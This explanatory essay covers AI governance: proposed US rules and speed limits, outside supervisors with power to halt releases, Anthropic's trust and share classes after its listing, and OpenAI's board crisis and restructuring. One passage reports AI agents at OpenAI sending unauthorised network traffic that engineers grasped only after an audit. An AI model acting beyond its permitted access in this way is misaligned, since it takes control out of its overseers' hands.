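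No comparable federal law exists. Mehta proposes that two agencies in the US Commerce Department collect reports of AI incidents, but neither can require them. He also points out that most regulation applies when a company releases a product, so it largely misses systems that a company uses only for its own research. California partly fills that gap by requiring the largest developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

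Amodei wants Congress to go further, and in his November essay he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. According to thezvi, he considers these principles a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override the states.

Mehta suggests one way to set a speed limit, borrowed from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital when lending across the economy grew dangerously fast. AI companies would instead owe more testing, more independent audits and slower deployment when the sector as a whole advanced quickly. The calculation starts with a model's "effective compute-at-risk":

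compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach scores run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used models. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations that scored 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach would have a compute-at-risk of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the leading companies' total compute-at-risk rose quickly, requirements would tighten for all of them at once, so no company would fall behind by complying. Mehta calls the figure an estimate and proposes starting with a voluntary trial, which a company that wanted to move quickly could decline to join.

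American rules also don't bind foreign companies. If American companies waited four months, open models from China and elsewhere could roughly catch up, although some of those models learn from American ones, so their progress might slow too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* still suggests that starting with domestic regulation, before any international deal, may be good.

### A contract first, then a law

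Rosenbacke and colleagues agree in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow only its own work. They propose a series of steps, starting with one that a company can take next week.

In the first stage, a company publishes who can stop a release or training run and who can override them. It also publishes how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking keeps falling behind, the company is starting new models before anyone has properly understood the last one. None of this requires the company to slow down or reveal what its models can do, so it should lose little by going first.

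The second stage is a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare Anthropic's evaluators unfavourably with bank supervisors, who don't depend on the bank for their pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product. They want a pooled fund to pay a supervisor whom the company can't dismiss. The supervisor could block three things:

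- a training run above a set amount of computing;
- the release of a model above a set level of capability;
- AI agents acting outside a closed test environment.

These powers would take effect only once an agreed number of companies had signed, as with a treaty. That deals with the problem in the example, because A would promise to wait only if B did, and so would never be left with 2. New York's banks had a similar arrangement before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined members when rumours spread and expelled those that failed.

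Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a law with licences and penalties as their third stage because a contract may not be enough. A company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They also think customers would reward the first company to publish, since a hospital or bank has to be able to defend relying on an AI system, but they admit this depends on customers asking. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they may be a little optimistic about demand.

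### What rules still need from inside a company

Rules need supporters, and how companies govern themselves can affect which laws they ask legislators for. In the example, when A has a trust and B doesn't, A gets 2 and B gets 10. A fine that made both wait would give each of them 8, so A should lobby for it and B should lobby against it. If neither had a trust, each would get 5 without the fine, so both should want it, provided each believed it would bind the other.

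The record in California only roughly fits this. Anthropic endorsed SB-53 before it passed, while OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as complying with the state's rules. But OpenAI also has an unusual structure, with a nonprofit above its board, so such a structure doesn't always make a company welcome state regulation. A year earlier, OpenAI had opposed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, and Anthropic had asked legislators to remove the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. Anthropic later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. Neither company wanted a regulator that could step in early, the power that would have mattered most to the imaginary company's testers.

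Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The Commission can examine a model directly, but it first needs a reason to, and in most cases that reason will come from a tester recording an awkward result and a manager leaving it in the report.

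Deadlines for reporting incidents have the same weakness, because they help only after someone inside the company has recognised an incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

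## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its managers and founders?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose directors who might stop the company from releasing a model, but it can't stop a release itself. Under the rules that came with the stock market listing of 19 November 2026, the trustees choose three of the seven directors alone. They also nominate a fourth, who would give them a majority, but they need the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trust can therefore overrule management only if the founders have accepted a fourth director who later votes against them. The blogger thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, also thinks the founders could overrule the trust if employees joined them.

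### How the trust gained a majority and lost it

When Anthropic created the trust in 2023, it gave the trustees a special class of stock that let them elect a growing number of directors, as Morley and colleagues explained. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, pieced together the trust's progress in a 2026 forum post and gave September 2027 as the deadline for that number to reach a majority of the board.

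The trustees gained a board majority more than a year early and kept it for 38 days. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that they had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that the trust's appointees now made up most of the board. On 22 May Jay Kreps, a software executive appointed by the trust, stepped down, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by the stockholders. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported that the seat was still empty on 7 October and urged the trustees to fill it. They apparently didn't need the founders' consent to do so under the charter in force at the time.

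Outsiders had trouble telling which directors the trust had appointed. When Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board in February 2026, Anthropic didn't say who had appointed him. Kingston first assumed that the trust had, then decided that Anthropic was probably counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as a trust appointee. Months later, loops concluded by elimination that the trust must have appointed Liddell, because the common stockholders had elected both Amodeis. The difference matters because the trust doesn't gain an independent vote by formally appointing the company's own president.

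### Who the trustees are

In 2026 the trustees, who choose their own successors, didn't keep all five seats full. At one point Kingston counted only three trustees. By late October there were four, according to Lichtenberg:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director of GiveWell.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
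- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

Anthropic had also announced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs, as a trustee, but he wasn't among the four.

None of the current trustees has made a career of AI safety research, though one of the original five founded an AI safety research group. Kingston thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the risk of people losing control of AI, though he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. thezvi concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

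People with this experience can probably judge whether a board candidate is independent and careful, but they would find it harder to judge whether a particular flaw in a model justifies a three-month delay. Stubbs could follow a technical report better than most, but the trustees would still depend on Anthropic's testers, or on outside evaluators such as METR, to interpret the results.

### What the listing changed

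Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised another $26 billion, bringing the total to over $107 billion. The shares ended their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

The buyers got very little say in return. Anthropic's five classes of stock separate votes from money almost completely.

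| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's own charitable fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the seven founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
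| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |

Class F and Class T have one share each. Because Class F carries a fixed percentage of the vote, Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' voting power. The founders, who have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity, can also give away nearly all their own shares and keep control.

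The founders' share of the vote is larger than 50.1% because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express put each founder's holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the listing. Seven such holdings come to 11.2%, so the founders could cast about 61% of the general vote if they all agreed.

Founder control of this kind is common. According to Lichtenberg, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust's share sets Anthropic apart. The company told investors that its structure had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

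### Who elects the seven directors

In its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board. The word "generally" covers an important exception. According to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, the seats divide like this:

- The trust alone elects three directors.
- Stockholders elect three in the general vote, which the founders control.
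- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

Four of the seven seats count as the trust's only when the committee has accepted the trust's nominee. Some outlets, including The Tech Portal, left out this condition.

Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the committee that can reject the trust's nominee. She can do so under Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, which Anthropic qualifies for because the trust can elect most of its directors, as KSL reported.

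The seventh director may be the most independent person on the board. The trustees can't remove this director without the committee, and the founders can't do it with their 50.1%, which doesn't apply to Class T seats. But the founders can wait for a nominee they like, since they lose little while the seat is empty. The trustees must either nominate someone the founders will accept or go without a fourth director.

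When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the trust if loops is right. Testers with a worrying result would naturally take it to this committee. Reuters' account of the filing, carried by KSL, doesn't mention any power to block a release, so the committee would probably have to persuade the full board to do so.

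Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can have one. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and a trust appointee, owned 9,410 shares, worth about $781,000 at the offer price. Liddell proposed to buy $3 million of stock in the listing. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million, though he couldn't take that money back for himself.

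If a delay cut the share price by 5%, Hastings's own shares would lose about $39,000 and the shares Liddell bought would lose about $150,000. Each founder's stake would lose nearly $1 billion, although most of that would otherwise have been donated. The trust's appointees are therefore much freer to accept a delay than the founders, though they aren't entirely disinterested.

### If the trustees oppose a launch

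Suppose Anthropic has finished a model and management wants to release it on Monday. The trustees think it's unsafe.

The trustees can overrule a decision only if they hear about it in time. The charter in force before the listing required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, and loops gave two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Selling customers access to a model is different from transferring it, so the trustees might learn of a release only if a director or an employee told them. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders, which should usually give them some warning.

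The trustees can't vote on the release, so they would have to persuade directors to call a board meeting and propose a delay. Directors don't have to follow the trustees' instructions. Even a director the trust appointed has to decide what is best for the company and its public purpose, and may conclude that the trustees are wrong.

If the trust's three directors vote for the delay and the three elected by the general vote oppose it, the seventh director casts the deciding vote.

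| Seventh seat | Votes for and against a delay | What happens on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Director sides with the trustees | 4–3 | The model waits |
| Director sides with management | 3–4 | The model goes out |
| Empty | 3–3 | The model goes out, unless the chief executive changes his mind |

The outcome in the last row depends on who breaks a tie. Before the listing, the charter gave the chief executive an extra vote when the board split evenly, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the new charter keeps that rule, Dario Amodei would decide; otherwise the proposal would fail for lack of a majority, and management could go ahead as planned. An empty seat helps management either way. The board had this three-against-three split for most of the summer of 2026.

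If the trustees lost the vote, they would have few options. They could replace their own three directors, but those three already agree with them. They would need the committee's consent to remove the seventh director. If one of their own directors had instead voted with management, the trustees could replace that director, but finding someone suitable might take weeks, and the model would already be on sale.

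If the board voted 4–3 for the delay, the founders would have no quick way to reverse it. They already choose the other three directors, and their votes can't remove the trust's directors. Management would have to obey the board, but the founders could still threaten to resign and take colleagues with them, which no class of stock can prevent.

### Dismissing the chief executive

Trustees who repeatedly lost such votes might decide that the company needed a different chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss him themselves. A full board could do so with four votes, so the seventh director would again have the deciding vote.

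With the seventh seat empty, the trustees would be in a stronger position to dismiss Amodei than to delay a model. Under the charter before the listing, he couldn't break a tie if he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal. If he also abstained from the vote itself, the trust's three directors would win 3–2. But it isn't clear that he would have to abstain, and if he voted against his removal, the board would tie 3–3 and he would stay in office.

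After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Time reported that he told them it couldn't. The present rules do make a sudden dismissal difficult, whether or not the chief executive deserves it, because the trustees need either a fourth director or an abstention.

### If the founders disagree with each other

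The founders can disagree about how to cast the Class F share. Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote, and a majority decides. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold only two of the seven votes. Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah hold the other five.

If four of those five thought the trustees were right about a model, they could use the Class F share to replace the directors who had voted to launch it, though that would also be too slow to stop the launch on Monday. But a chief executive who expected to lose a vote among his co-founders would have good reason to compromise. The trustees may also find it easier to persuade four founders than to overcome opposition from all seven.

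Ordinary investors gain influence if the founders can't reach a majority. If one founder left, for example, the remaining six might split three to three. The Class F share's votes would then divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 70% of the Class A votes backed one board candidate, 70% of the Class F votes would go to that candidate too, so investors would in effect choose the director. The founders would still have some influence, because they own about 22% of the Class A shares.

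None of this has happened. The Straits Times noted that the seven founders had stayed together in the five years since starting the company, and some of them met more than a decade ago. A public split over one model seems unlikely, though the founders' new wealth and a harder market could change that.

### Could founders and employees overrule the trust?

thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees hold their power only as long as the founders and enough of the staff tolerate them.

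Other evidence fits his reading without confirming it. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that employees' Class E shares would carry votes on limited matters but didn't say which ones. Before the filing, The Information had reported that employees would get stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Those issues could include a dispute between the founders and the trust. But the Associated Press and Reuters, which both explained how the board elections work, mentioned no such power.

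An override of this kind would probably be a stockholder vote to change or end the trust's powers, not a vote on a particular model. Listed companies usually need weeks to hold such a vote, so the founders couldn't use one to launch a model within days. But trustees who expected to lose the vote might object only in the most dangerous cases, or never.

According to thezvi, Anthropic allots Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. It's hard to predict whether these employees would side with the trustees or the managers. People who give away most of their stock may care more than their colleagues about the company's mission, but they might also want the share price to rise so that their charities receive more, and they work for the managers whom the trustees would be opposing.

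### Could investors abolish the trust?

In the 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman worried about investors' power over the trust, because Anthropic hadn't said how large a majority of stockholders could change it. If a few big investors could reach that threshold together, the trustees could do only what those investors allowed.

He then obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. He reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the charter did contain the voting thresholds for changing the trust's terms, but that all his concerns still stood in some form. Finding nothing worse reassured him slightly.

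Anthropic has since answered part of the objection by letting the trustees appoint directors. In 2024 it had only promised that directors appointed by the trustees would become a majority of the board, and in April 2026 it announced that they had.

The charter itself also gives investors less power to bypass the trustees than Stein-Perlman feared. loops read the version that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 and found nothing that would let other stockholders override the trust. Those stockholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes. Any power to abolish the trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, a separate contract. However, loops was describing the company before the listing and expected Anthropic to amend the charter again.

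The trust probably has some power to overrule Anthropic's managers and founders. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that found Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but pointed out that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a power of termination, which Fortune called a "kill switch".

The listing has made it harder for outside investors to use that power by themselves. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but they hold Class N stock, which carries no vote on general matters. If changing or abolishing the trust took 75% of the general vote, a figure used here only for illustration, outside investors could not do it without the founders, because everyone except the founders holds at most about 39%. The founders, with 61%, could do it if they won another 14 points, or roughly a third of the votes that other people hold.

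This calculation could be wrong if the trust agreement counts votes differently, for example by giving Amazon and Google a vote on this question. But if it is roughly right, the trustees are fairly safe from the investors Stein-Perlman had in mind. His objection now applies more to the seven founders, whose decisions the trustees might need to oppose.

### After the founders leave

The Class F share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time, but the trust's share has no expiry date.

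Investors would then control the general vote, which elects only three of the seven directors. To slow them down, Anthropic's board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, with one group up for election each year. Investors might then be able to replace only one director a year.

thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. It would certainly be stronger in one respect, since the founders would no longer control the nominating committee and so couldn't block the seventh director. But the founders' votes also protect the trust from investors. Without them, other stockholders would hold the whole general vote, and a large enough majority might be able to use whatever power of termination the trust agreement contains. Gathering that majority would be difficult at a company with so many small shareholders, many of whom never vote.

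Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its share. KSL reported that if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the share, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so they would offer much weaker protection than a board majority that the trust had chosen.

### What outsiders still can't check

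In early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which loops thought might require it to appoint particular people as directors. The trust doesn't have to file public reports about itself. loops hoped Anthropic would publish both documents as part of the listing, but the Associated Press and Reuters reports on the prospectus don't mention that it did.

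Investors and the public would need to see both agreements to know whether the trust can survive a dispute with management. The agreements should show what majority can change the trust, whose shares count towards it, and whether the trustees have promised anyone a seat on the board. Publishing them would have little downside for Anthropic and would help the trustees, since directors and managers are more likely to take the trustees seriously if everyone can see that they are hard to remove.

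The trustees are not publicly known to have opposed management over a release or removed a director. They may never have disagreed with the company strongly enough, may have changed decisions through private advice, or may have avoided a conflict they expected to lose. They left a board seat empty from May to October 2026, although appointing one director would have restored their majority. This is the best evidence that they weren't eager to use their power, but they might have been waiting for the new rules to take effect or struggling to find someone suitable.

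Outsiders should learn more about any future dispute now that Anthropic is a public company. Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press that investors' questions, and the company's wish to keep their trust, could produce as much accountability as the formal structure. American securities rules also generally give a listed company four business days to announce that a director has left, and if the director resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates, it must describe the disagreement. Trustees could therefore no longer quietly remove a director for approving a launch. A trustee who resigned in protest might still leave without a public explanation, because the rule covers directors, not the people who choose them.

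## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power

OpenAI's nonprofit directors, unlike Anthropic's trustees, have openly used their power against management. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They had the legal right to do so, but he was back in the job within five days. A year later OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, mainly to raise more money.

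### A board that owed investors nothing

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Altman testified in 2026 that the founders didn't want one person in charge of AGI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). They once asked Musk what would happen if he controlled OpenAI and then died. He said he hadn't thought about it much, but that his children might inherit control.

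Donations couldn't pay for the computing OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. This "capped-profit" company limited how much each investor could receive. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. The nonprofit had a right to everything above the caps.

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duties to the mission. OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit and suggested that they view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors elected none of the directors. Microsoft put in more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder, but it had no seat on the board. An investor who lost money because the board delayed a model would have had little basis for a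 lawsuit.

By late 2023 three directors had left without being replaced, leaving six. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo (who ran the question-and-answer website Quora), Helen Toner (an AI policy researcher) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur). The three outsiders needed one more vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever provided it.

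### Five days in November

Sutskever had spent nearly a year collecting evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger*. He testified that he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had long discussed removing Altman.

On Friday 17 November the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were dismissing him. Their public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair, and Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning.

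On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or the company's financial, business or safety practices.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Around midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. During these days the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which might have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies.

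By Monday morning most of the staff had signed an open letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who later called his reversal a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

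Late on Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on a new board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. According to the summary, the previous board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board had moved quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond, and hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

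### Formal power and effective power

OpenAI's documents gave the directors the formal power to dismiss Altman, and no court questioned it. Reuters reported at the time that some investors considered suing, but they had few rights to enforce. The directors' effective power, meaning what they could do once others responded, lasted about three days because they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff.

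The staff had financial as well as personal reasons to want Altman back. Many expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer also let them quit without losing their salaries or abandoning their research.

Microsoft's offer to hire all the staff also changed what the directors could achieve for the mission. If the staff had scattered, OpenAI's work would have slowed, and a nonprofit that feared the technology might have accepted that. In their letter, the staff claimed that directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But with the offer, the same people could continue the same research at a company whose shareholders elect its board. The nonprofit would have lost control of the work without slowing it much, so even a director who cared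 only about the mission had good reason to give in.

The board's defeat doesn't show that it would have lost a dispute over a product release, because a board can have more effective power over some decisions than others. Employees who would resign over the loss of a leader they admire might only complain about a three-month delay to a product, and Microsoft would hardly have offered jobs to 770 people because of such a delay.

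### What went wrong

OpenAI's directors had complete legal control and still couldn't keep one executive out of his job. Many people concluded that the nonprofit structure had failed, but a board elected by shareholders would also struggle if nearly all the company's employees threatened to join a partner, and it would face angry shareholders too. The episode is more a warning to anyone whose main power is to replace people, including Anthropic's trustees, than a case against nonprofits.

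Others blame the directors for handling the dismissal badly, and plenty of the trial testimony supports them. Sutskever agreed that the process "seemed rushed". Nadella called it "amateur city" and said that nobody had clearly explained the dismissal to him. Murati testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet she wanted him to stay, pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

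The directors might have prevented Altman's return if they had shown staff their evidence, briefed Microsoft and found a successor who supported the decision to fire him. Toner said later that they kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine the board if he found out. Although they spent months preparing the case against him, they apparently spent very little time planning for the aftermath.

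A third view is that the dispute wasn't about safety. The directors didn't delay or restrict a model, so the dismissal doesn't fit the definition of a costly safety choice. But a board can stop a dangerous release only if it has accurate information about it, and some of the complaints were about false or missing information. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication".

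Both witnesses had interests of their own. Murati now runs another AI company. Zilis works for Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and she has four children with him. Gold and Delouya reported that when Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the directors no longer trusted what their chief executive told them, and that they lost because they hadn't persuaded anyone else. The episode didn't show whether the same board could have held back the release of a finished model.

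### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's need for money grew quickly after Altman's return. Investors valued the company at $157 billion in October 2024, and within months it was reportedly raising more at $340 billion. Some investors wanted a simpler structure in exchange for their money. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in 2025 to lead a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

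OpenAI had published its plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain is a campaign against the plan by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from advocacy groups. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) says the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder, and the PBC's directors would only have had to balance the mission against profit.

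State officials had the power to object because OpenAI was a charity. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 after reports that OpenAI intended to convert. Her office hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets.

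On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Ten days later, its lawyers told Bonta in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition "advances serious misconceptions".

Negotiations over the details lasted until October, when Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the plan and the outcome.

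| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and can veto decisions on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant; no caps |

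Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's plan, but a significant downgrade from the control the nonprofit had before. OpenAI needed the restructuring to raise money, and Jennings and Bonta could have gone to court to stop it. That seems the most likely explanation for the reversal, since OpenAI had announced the original plan without any sign that its board objected.

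### What the Foundation controls

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the new company's ordinary shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from separate Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors.

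Other shareholders can't choose directors, but they can remove some. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. That threshold will fall as OpenAI issues new shares and dilutes the Foundation's stake. If the stake were 15%, they would need about 78%.

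The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the Foundation's written approval before the company can:

- change its mission;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- with limited exceptions, issue new stock that can vote on directors.

The Foundation must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The office can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The office can't veto the proposal, but the notice period gives it enough time to go to court.

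Unlike Anthropic's trust, the Foundation has a lot of money at stake. EconoTimes put its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, of which $140.2 billion was equity. A delay that reduced OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $7 billion on the equity alone. The rest of its holdings is a warrant for further shares, which pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so its value would have to reach at least $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution.

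The company's charter partly deals with this by forbidding directors to consider the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation, on safety and security issues. The directors wouldn't keep the money in any case. The Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025, so it could lose several billion dollars and still make the same grants. However, in October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks.

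### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The Foundation's board has the power to dismiss the company's directors, but it would mostly be dismissing its own members. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance".

Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that for directors who sit on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. His criticism is fair for the years since 2023, but the old board did try to impose its judgment on the business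 that November. Their successors will remember that three of the four directors who tried lost their seats.

The state agreements address the overlap between the two boards in two ways. Directors who serve on both must take annual training on their separate duties from outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. The agreements also gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board.

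In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated AI models for the US government. The Foundation says he can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. His appointment gives the Foundation the two directors outside the company's board that Delaware required. Under California's memorandum, however, a "current" director is to serve only on the Foundation's board, which seems to mean that someone who was already a Foundation director in 2025 should leave the company's board. The Foundation didn't announce such a departure when it appointed Christiano.

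Christiano is probably better able to judge a disputed test result than any of Anthropic's trustees. Meanwhile, two financiers, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the Bank of New York Mellon, joined OpenAI's own board as the company prepared for a possible stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

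### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can stop the company from releasing a model. Altman was an early member but left in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who joined that year, is now the chair. The state agreements bar the chair from serving on the company's board but entitle him to attend its meetings and see everything its directors see about safety.

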